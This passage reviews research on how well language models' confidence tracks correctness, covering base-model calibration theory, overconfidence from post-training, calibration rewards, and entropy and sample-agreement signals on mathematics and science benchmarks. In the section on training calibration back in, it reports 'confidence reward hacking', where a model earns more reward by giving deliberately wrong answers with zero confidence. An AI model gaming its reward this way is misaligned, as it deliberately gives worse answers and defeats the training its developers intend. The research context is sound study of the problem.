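The complication is that a model produces one token at a time and cannot rescale whole answers directly. If a response about the capital of France begins with "The", it may still end in Paris or in Rome. To make Paris less likely overall, the model has to adjust its first token according to how often each possible opening leads to Paris. Let $g(z)$ be the probability that a response beginning with the text $z$ ends in the favourite answer, and let $w$ be the new odds of that answer divided by the old odds, which is 0.64 in the example. The adjusted probability of the next token is then

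$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (w-1)\,g(z_{\le i})\bigr]$$

The model already computes the original probability. Computing $g$ is harder because the model must estimate, from the first token onwards, which answer its response will reach, though it does not need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions for which it can predict its own distribution of answers before writing anything.

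The argument has three links, with different levels of support:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no rescaling of its confidence in its favourite answer would lower the loss | Full proof |
| Training leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumption, backed by an earlier theorem about an idealised form of training |
| The rescaling is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proof that a small added circuit could compute it, but not that training would learn it |

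The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because people often write the wrong answer. The same problem might arise in a scientific field where most of the published text predates an important correction.

The theory allows confidence to be the same for every question, as with signal B in the first section. But if confidence is calibrated and varies between questions, it must rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. An extension of the theorem covers several groups of questions at once, as long as the model can also recognise which group a question belongs to. If that holds for physics and biology, a base model should not be too confident in one and too cautious in the other.

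### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training can break this calibration, because reinforcement learning and related methods do not minimise cross-entropy loss. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because a model often cannot predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. In both cases the theory only removes the reason to expect calibration, and does not predict the size or direction of the error.

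They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Two of the four datasets contain school and competition mathematics problems, and the other two contain general-knowledge questions. For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning.

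Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one, because it spreads its probability over more answers when it lacks the knowledge.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. These models differ from their base versions in many ways, so comparing versions within one family is more informative. One version of Mistral 7B was trained further on example responses, using the same loss as the base model. A second version had this training followed by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The second version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the first version were better calibrated.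 This fits the theory, though the evidence comes from a single family.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of samples. A model could lower its loss by favouring traces that lead to that answer, but it cannot identify those traces at the first token. Relabelling can correct consistent underconfidence like this.

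Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five base models to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, the distribution of answers the original model would give. Calibration error was low where the add-on succeeded and high where it failed, mainly in step-by-step reasoning. Measuring the add-on's success requires no answer key, so in principle it could warn of poor calibration in advance in a field with few graded questions. However, none of the four datasets covers specialised science.

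In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), found that base models were often calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that a model could learn to predict whether it would know an answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was less calibrated after post-training. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that the report did not examine how the scores had shifted, for instance whether they had collapsed towards 0 and 1.

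*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the prompt as a chat, which is how most people use these models, added another 2.7 points of ECE. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested.

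The Llama-3.1-70B result from Matta and colleagues fits less well, because the model was already far from calibrated before preference training. Their test is too small to outweigh the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that a given base model is calibrated on a given set of questions.

### Why rewards for correct answers produce overconfidence

Reasoning models are usually trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a model's top answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. If the model samples them in those proportions, its expected reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always gives its top answer, the expected reward is 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the top answer's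 frequency towards 100%, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that unless training explicitly preserves variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This can't be right as stated, because a model that divides its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward. Their proof shows only that a single-response solution is among the best. But the weaker claim, that the reward does not favour keeping any uncertainty, is enough to explain overconfidence.

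Their measurements agree with it. When they trained Qwen3-8B in this way, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was therefore already badly overconfident before this round of training, which made the problem moderately worse.

The stated confidence of some recent commercial models shows the same weakness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on an unfamiliar task, matching written answers to authors of different ages. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, but three others scored near chance while reporting average confidences of 73–88%.

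### When does falling entropy mean progress?

The change in uncertainty over the final answer as a reasoning trace gets longer is a further signal. Suppose a model working on the sotorasib question gives G12C, the right target, a probability of 0.6, with 0.3 for G12D and 0.1 for G12V. It then writes, falsely, that the drug binds to an aspartate, and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The entropy over the answers falls from 0.90 to 0.39 nats, even though the probability of the right answer falls by a factor of twelve.

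Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which a fall in entropy is a good sign. Let $\delta_k$ be the reduction in answer entropy at step $k$, and let $\Delta_k^{*}$ be the gain in the log-probability of the right answer at the same step. The assumption is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_k^{*} \mid \delta_k > 0\right] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

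In words, steps that make the model more certain must, on average, also make the right answer more probable. Individual steps can still mislead.

They prove that a model that closely matches its training text will learn the links between reasoning and conclusions in that text. These links make a trace informative about the model's own answer, which may be wrong. Training on worked solutions that end in correct answers should make the trace informative about the correct answer too, and reinforcement learning should strengthen this link. They assume this link and do not derive it from any training method, so it is a hypothesis.

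Testing the assumption itself would require too much computation, so they used a substitute. They cut each trace at regular points, sampled 16 continuations from each, and estimated the answer entropy and the probability of the right answer. The alignment coefficient is the correlation, along a trace, between the entropy and the negative log-probability of the right answer. A positive value means that certainty and correctness rise together. They tested sixteen models on two sets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), school science questions (ARC) and competition algebra (MATH). Seven of the results were:

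| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base | −0.53 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
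| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning raised the coefficient in almost every pair. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also trained the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked solutions to school problems, and its coefficient changed from negative to positive during training. This is better evidence that training causes the change than a comparison of finished models. Shuffling the tokens of the partial traces brought the coefficient close to zero or below it, so the effect depends on the content of the reasoning, not just its length.

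They describe alignment in base models as generally weak or negative, but both Qwen base models had alignment scores above 0.6 on GSM8K. They also conclude that models optimised for reasoning align best. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, the only model they list as trained with reinforcement learning, scored below the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on all four datasets and had the lowest MATH score of all sixteen models. This may be because they stopped every response at 600 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model on a competition problem, and counted unfinished responses as a separate empty answer.

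The coefficient is also hard to separate from accuracy. If a trace ends with certainty in the right answer, the entropy and the negative log-probability of the right answer both fall to zero, which tends to make the correlation positive. If it ends with certainty in a wrong answer, the entropy falls while the negative log-probability rises. A model that is right more often will therefore tend to have a higher coefficient, regardless of how informative its uncertainty is. A second result avoids this problem. In well-aligned models, answer entropy could distinguish traces that would end correctly from those that would not, well before the answer appeared.

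The clearest failures came when the problems were too hard for the model. On MATH, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.01, compared with 0.73 for the 14B version. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also expect failures on questions unlike the training data, but did not test this separately. Questions in specialised science can be both too hard for the model and unlike its training data.

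These results are compatible with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. Post-training damages calibration in one study and helps in the other, but the studies measure different things. Post-training can make a model's steps more likely to lead towards the right answer while making its final confidence too high. Base models were well calibrated only when they answered directly, and both studies found problems once they wrote out their reasoning.

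### Training calibration back in

The simplest repair leaves the model as it is. Temperature scaling uses a set of graded answers to choose the softmax temperature that makes the probabilities most accurate, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes its use on language models that have lost their calibration. A more ambitious approach is to make the model state a confidence $c$ and to reward it for accuracy in both the answer and the confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains the best-known version, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. It adds a Brier score to the usual reward, giving $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

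$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2$$

This is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore scores highest when its stated confidence matches its probability of being correct and, because $p^2$ rises with $p$, when it chooses the answer most likely to be correct.

Small changes to the reward can undo this. With the Brier score alone, a model that reports its 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of $-0.24$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The same problem arises if the Brier score has too much weight in the combined reward. At double weight, a model that reports its 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$, which is again less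 than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Tan and colleagues prove that the combined reward is safe only if the weight is at most 1, and they observed the hacking on some questions in ordinary datasets when they used unsafe rewards.

A safe reward may still be hard to optimise. Ma, Wen and colleagues found that the method of Damani and colleagues improved calibration but lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training. They show that in an overconfident model, under certain conditions, the change that most increases accuracy conflicts with the change that most reduces calibration error. They therefore apply the accuracy reward only to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and it matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

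Other methods change what the model reports. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written percentage with the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly because no random sampling is involved. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model report one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. This comes closer to measuring whether the reasoning is sound, but the confidence in the reasoning must be tested separately, against judgements of the steps.

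Jenane, Walha and colleagues (*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, 2026) trained a model to predict how much its samples would vary. They measured the spread of sampled responses to general-knowledge questions and used graded answers to convert it into a probability of error. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for stating a number close to that probability. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a Brier reward based on whether each answer was right. They tested both on new general-knowledge questions and on school mathematics, which was not part of this training.

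| Method | ECE, general knowledge | AUROC, general knowledge | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| No extra training, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Trained on correctness | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Trained on spread of samples | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The method based on samples was much better calibrated in mathematics, where training on correctness had not helped calibration. On the unfamiliar subject, both trained models were only slightly better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers than the untrained model was when it reasoned about its uncertainty, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.62. An ECE of 0.03 with an AUROC of 0.67 means that the stated uncertainty was about right on average but was a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

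### What does a model learn when it learns to predict its accuracy?

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer a possible explanation for this gap. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict how much probability they would give to the right option in a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems. All the test questions came from categories left out of training. For MedMCQA, for example, the models were trained on 18 categories and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

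Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy. Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, although the trained models reported confidence through a probe instead of in words, so the figures do not isolate the effect of training. Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. With $M$ options and an entropy of $H$ over them,

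$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

For Qwen3.5-9B on the new medical topics, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When the model reliably chose a wrong option, its predicted accuracy was often high and never fell below the 25% expected from guessing. In arithmetic the order was reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency.

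Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, while training had included harder multiplication and easy addition. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or other academic subjects, their confidence no longer tracked accuracy more closely than consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to true accuracy for questions similar to the training set and closer to consistency for dissimilar ones. The models learned to track consistency early in training. In the academic and medical subjects, they later learned to track their accuracy on the training questions too, but this did not carry over to new topics.

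Yax and colleagues propose that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that the two may be indistinguishable within the model. If so, consistency is the best general guide to correctness available, but it cannot reveal errors that the model makes consistently. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still useful. However, training on graded questions from 18 medical categories did not teach the models where they were reliably wrong in three others. A laboratory that wants a trained signal to detect such errors would probably need graded answers from its own specialty.

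None of this necessarily amounts to self-knowledge. Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a "first-person" form of metacognition, meaning that the model reads its own internal state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that this kind of claim needs a task nobody could solve from the input alone. They found that classifiers given only the input did as well as the models in one earlier experiment that had seemed to show introspection. A similar comparison would help test consistency tracking, because some questions look difficult to any reader, and a model could learn to recognise them without consulting its own state.

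## How well does it predict correct answers in mathematics and science questions?

Researchers can use an answer key to test how well a signal separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, whether or not the model uses information about its own internal state. School mathematics is a convenient starting point because a program can mark thousands of answers. Some recent studies also look for signs of error in the reasoning trace before the answer appears.

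### Signals that follow a reasoning trace

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token of a reasoning trace. They used three measures: token entropy; $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token; and an estimate of how much $p$ would vary if the model's parameters were slightly different. They calculated each measure for both the next token and the final answer the model went on to give, which produced six curves per trace. For each curve they recorded the average level in the early, middle and late parts, the slope, and how closely a straight line fits. They then trained a simple classifier on graded traces to predict from these 30 numbers whether the answer was right.

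They tested five small models on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems that use unusual words. The AUROCs were:

| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The best result on GSM8K, 0.807, came from the model that did worst on ProntoQA, where its score was close to chance. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that the models have probably seen GSM8K in training and ProntoQA may be a better test of unfamiliar reasoning. If so, the ProntoQA results are the better guide to specialised science, and four of the five are below 0.7.

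Traces that ended in a wrong answer usually had higher uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty fell less as the trace went on. The AUROC reached 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens, which Grünefeld and colleagues take as a sign that a program could stop a failing trace early. But 300 tokens can be most of a solution to a school problem, so stopping there may not be very early.

The curves are hard to use for finding the mistake. In one example, Qwen3 correctly calculated two probabilities, 50% and 25%, and then had to state how much more likely one event was than the other. It answered with the ratio, 200%, but the reference answer was the difference, 25%. Uncertainty at that point rose to about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens. However, the trace had several other peaks, and the largest were at its opening and at the heading before the final answer, where there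 was no reasoning.

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tracks uncertainty about the final answer instead. After each step of a solution by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhao sampled five continuations and calculated the entropy of the answers they reached. Zhao calls a solution monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next, so a solution whose entropy stays at zero also counts as monotone.

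Of the solutions to 300 GSM8K problems, 221 were monotone, and 152 of these (68.8%) were right. Of the other 79, 37 (46.8%) were right. The difference is 21.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 34.3), and the odds ratio for a right answer is 2.50.

A gap in accuracy can look larger than the ranking it represents. For any signal with only two values, pass and fail, the AUROC depends on the share of right answers that pass, $q^{+}$, and the share of wrong answers that pass, $q^{-}$:

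$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(q^{+} - q^{-})$$

In the 300 problems, 152 of 189 right answers and 69 of 111 wrong answers passed, so the AUROC is only 0.59. The same calculation for Zhao's other experiments gives somewhat higher values:

| Problems | Share monotone | Accuracy if monotone | Accuracy if not | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 68.8% | 46.8% | 0.59 |
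| All 1,319 in the GSM8K test set | 68% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| 500 from MATH | 27% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 0.64 |
| 300 from GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 40% | 72.3% | 37.6% | 0.67 |

The 21.9-point gap may also be an overestimate. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the gaps ranged from 5.2 to 13.8 points and averaged 9.1. Overall accuracy on the full test set works out at about 90%, compared with 63% on the first 300 problems. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the two runs must have differed in something besides the number of problems.

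The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness (a correlation of −0.06). One likely reason is that easy questions start with low entropy, which leaves little room for it to fall. Longer solutions give entropy more opportunities to rise, and with five samples per step it will sometimes rise by chance. After Zhao adjusted for length and for agreement among three complete solutions, the odds ratio was still about 2.4. But trusting shorter solutions first gave nearly the same risk-coverage curve overall, and agreement among three or five complete solutions did slightly better at the same coverage.

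Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities gets worse as a solution proceeds, with an ECE of 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth. This probably has more to do with the difficulty of the problems than with the steps. At the first step, all 300 solutions had a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, and the average hardly changed later. When confidence is nearly constant, the ECE is just the difference between that constant and the accuracy. Only long solutions have an eighth step, and they tend to belong to harder problems.

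### How much do more samples help?

Comparing complete answers also works with commercial models. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang et al., 2026) drew five answers per question from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used the entropy of those answers to predict correctness. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.68 on 50 GSM8K problems and 0.66 on 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. The AUROC for individual models ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Sonnet 4.5, but those figures include 30 formatting tasks, on which entropy predicted correctness almost perfectly. They are also imprecise. GPT-4o got only two of the 50 GSM8K problems wrong, and the 95% interval for its overall AUROC runs from 0.51 to 0.77.

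Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how quickly such signals improve. They collected ten samples per question from three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and then calculated the AUROC from random subsets of up to eight. They compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer, the average confidence that the model stated in those samples, and the mean of the two numbers. Averaged over the models, the results were:

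| Signal | Samples | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, science and other technical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Both | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence predicted correct answers better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so most pairs of questions tie on agreement. Stated confidence has many more possible values, so it breaks the ties. With more samples, agreement can take more values and also correlates more strongly with stated confidence, so combining them adds less.

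Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not outperform stated confidence with up to eight samples. This is true on average, but in physics agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.786 for stated confidence, and agreement was also slightly ahead in engineering. The mathematics average also warrants some caution because a third of it comes from 60 competition problems. The published margins of error reflect the randomness of the samples but not the choice of questions.

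They also tried six ways of getting the model to state its confidence. In one, the model read the full trace in a separate pass and judged whether its steps were valid. In the sciences, this pass had an AUROC of 0.764, slightly below the 0.772 from asking for a confidence number along with the answer. Sampling a second answer was much more useful.

### Calibration across science questions

The largest study of calibration on science questions is by Müller and colleagues. It has two experiments, and they answer rather different questions.

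In the first, up to 20 open models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Confidence was the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other options. The instruction-tuned models had to answer immediately, while the reasoning models wrote out their reasoning first. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the harder part of the school science test ARC, and GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a simple search.

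Calibration error was higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer letter, though a few Mistral models were exceptions. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation. It differs from ordinary overconfidence because the probabilities hardly vary, so they give little information about which answers to doubt. The gpt-oss and Magistral reasoning models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were less polarised and better calibrated, and their traces seemed to compare several options before the final answer. Because the results differed by company and not by model size, Müller and colleagues suspect that details of training are responsible. This fits the argument that post-training removes the reason to expect calibration.

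They interpret the growing error as evidence that token probabilities work for recalling facts but not for reasoning. Their own warning about ECE suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the increase. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, its ECE is 0.09 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.49 where it gets 50% right. ECE could therefore rise from MMLU to GPQA just because GPQA is harder.

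The same effect can make a bad signal look good. Müller and colleagues compare two of their calibration plots. Accuracy clearly rises with confidence in the first but has no meaningful relationship with it in the second, yet the second has a lower (better) ECE and only a slightly worse AUROC. They recommend always reporting ECE with the plot and other measures.

The second experiment used long answers. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models answered 250 questions from each set, with ten samples per prompt. Besides the sets already mentioned, these included the easier ARC questions, the science test SciQ, the school problems in SVAMP, and SciBench, which contains college-level calculations from physics, chemistry and mathematics textbooks. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, so that the order of the options could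 not influence the answer. In total there were 685,000 answers, and the four signals behaved very differently:

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer frequency | Confidence matched accuracy well, in both multiple-choice and calculation questions |
| Verbalised confidence | A few high values dominated, with no meaningful link to accuracy in instruction-tuned models and a better one in some reasoning models |
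| P(True) | Values were close to 1 for several models, with no meaningful link to accuracy |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Values fell towards 0 as answers got longer |

The last signal multiplies one score per token. Each score is the share of probability on alternatives that keep the meaning. The signal fails for the same reason as any long product of probabilities. One sentence in the paper's conclusion describes these widely cited methods as well calibrated, but the results show the opposite, so the sentence must be missing a "not".

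Answer frequency is clearly the best predictor, but it benefits from how Müller and colleagues scored every sampled response, including those in the minority. Suppose that the ten verdicts on every option split seven to three, and that the majority is right for 70% of the options. Responses with a frequency of 0.7 are then right 70% of the time and those with a frequency of 0.3 are right 30% of the time, which gives perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.67. But a user who always takes the majority verdict sees a confidence of 0.7 every time and cannot tell which verdicts to doubt. In practice the splits vary, and harder question sets did produce more varied answers, so frequency clearly carried some information about the questions too. The plots don't show how much of the relationship between frequency and correctness comes from that information.

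Differences in models, prompts and measures explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Del and colleagues, who found stated confidence to be the stronger signal on average. Del and colleagues tested only reasoning models, and Müller and colleagues also found stated confidence more useful in reasoning models, especially the gpt-oss family on GPQA and SciBench. Del and colleagues asked for a confidence along with the answer, while Müller and colleagues asked for it afterwards. Del and colleagues also measured only ranking, which can be good even when calibration is poor. The practical difference between the signals is that answer frequency worked across all twelve models, whereas the usefulness of stated confidence depended heavily on the model.

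### Is uncertainty more reliable in biology than in mathematics?

MMLU-Pro allows comparisons between subjects because its roughly 12,000 questions, usually with ten options each, cover 14 subject categories. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) asked four models for just the number of the right option and used the entropy of that token as the measure of uncertainty. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the AUROC was 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics. The paper concludes that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge but not in those that depend on reasoning.

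Their other models support only part of this. Biology was ahead of mathematics in all four, but the largest model, Qwen 72B, still had an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics, the same as Phi-4 had in biology. The order also changes completely in the results of Del and colleagues, who used the same questions:

| Subject | Entropy, Phi-4 (2025) | Entropy, Qwen 72B (2025) | Agreement, 8 samples, three reasoning models (2026) | Agreement and stated confidence, 2 samples, same models (2026) |
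|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Chemistry | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Health | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

In the reasoning models, uncertainty predicts correct answers better in mathematics, chemistry and physics than in biology. The most likely explanation for the difference from Sychev and colleagues' results is that the studies measured uncertainty at different points. Sychev and colleagues measured entropy at the first tokens of an answer given without any working. At that point, entropy can reflect whether the model has learned a biology fact, but in a calculation it can reflect only how hard the question looks, because the model has not yet computed anything. The reasoning models finished the calculation first, so an error in one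 of several attempts showed up as disagreement between them. Training may also contribute, because reasoning models are trained on mathematics more than on any other subject. No experiment here changes one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

Sychev and colleagues tried to test the role of reasoning directly by having a larger model label whether each question needed complex reasoning. Phi-4's AUROC was 0.59 on questions that did not and 0.56 on questions that did. For Qwen 72B, it was 0.79 and 0.76. On the questions labelled as needing the most steps, Phi-4 scored 0.53, which is 0.06 below its score on those needing few and much smaller than the 0.18 gap between biology and mathematics. Errors in the labels would shrink the measured difference, but the labels as they stand leave most of the gap between the subjects unexplained.

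Their Mistral model had AUROCs of 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering, so its wrong answers tended to have slightly lower entropy than its right ones. The paper names the base version of this model in some places and the instruction-tuned version in others. If it was the base version, the format could explain the low AUROCs. In the study by Müller and colleagues, base models given the main prompt put an average of only 24% of their probability on the four answer letters. Entropy over the whole vocabulary would then mostly measure how likely the model was to write an option at all.

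A larger model's uncertainty seems to separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, and it answered 60.7% correctly on the first attempt. The average entropy over the answer options was 0.844 nats for right answers and 1.567 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$.

These figures are probably not token entropies in the usual sense. For right answers, the average entropy equals the average of $-\ln p_{\max}$ to six decimal places, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen letter. Entropy is never smaller than $-\ln p_{\max}$, and the two are equal only if all options with nonzero probability are equally likely. The recorded probabilities must therefore have been split equally among some number of letters, which a softmax would almost never produce. The signal appears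 to be a count of the letters with nonzero probability, with an entropy of 0 for one letter, 0.69 for two and 1.61 for five.

This crude signal was still useful. Sun flagged 61% of the questions as uncertain, and the model had answered 42.6% of these correctly, compared with 89.1% of the rest. Used as a pass-or-fail signal, the flag has an AUROC of about 0.73. When the program sent the flagged questions back to the model with its first answer and an instruction to start again, accuracy on them rose to 80.8%.

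That improvement also makes it less clear what the signal detected. First-attempt accuracy was only 14% in history and 16% in law, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and it rose to 75% and 66% after the second attempt. The model had the knowledge to answer most of these questions, so the first prompt or the way the program read the answers may have failed in those subjects, and high entropy may partly have reflected that failure. The signal flagged 99% of the history questions but only 38% of the physics questions, so some of its success comes from distinguishing between subjects.

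The signal was less consistent in other models. With a fixed pair of thresholds, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 32% of the flagged questions correctly and, by calculation, about 88% of the others. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73% and 80%. A threshold that works for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

### Harder questions and newer models

The most capable models make few errors on easy tests, so harder tests are needed to see whether uncertainty predicts their errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had experts check the exam, and only 668 questions passed without changes. The experts corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and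 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or reference answer had been wrong. If an overconfident model's stated confidence stays the same, each point of accuracy gained lowers its expected calibration error (ECE) by about a point. Flaws in the original exam can therefore make a model look more overconfident than it is.

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave a probability for each one before trying. The researchers analysed 87 of the conjectures after removing those that were already solved or badly stated. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, which is worse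 than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored.

Selecting problems that the model rated above 50% probably exaggerates its overconfidence, because estimates that are too high are more likely to pass that cutoff than estimates that are too low. But this can hardly explain a sixfold difference. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a complete proof. For example, it gave one problem a 90% chance, then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

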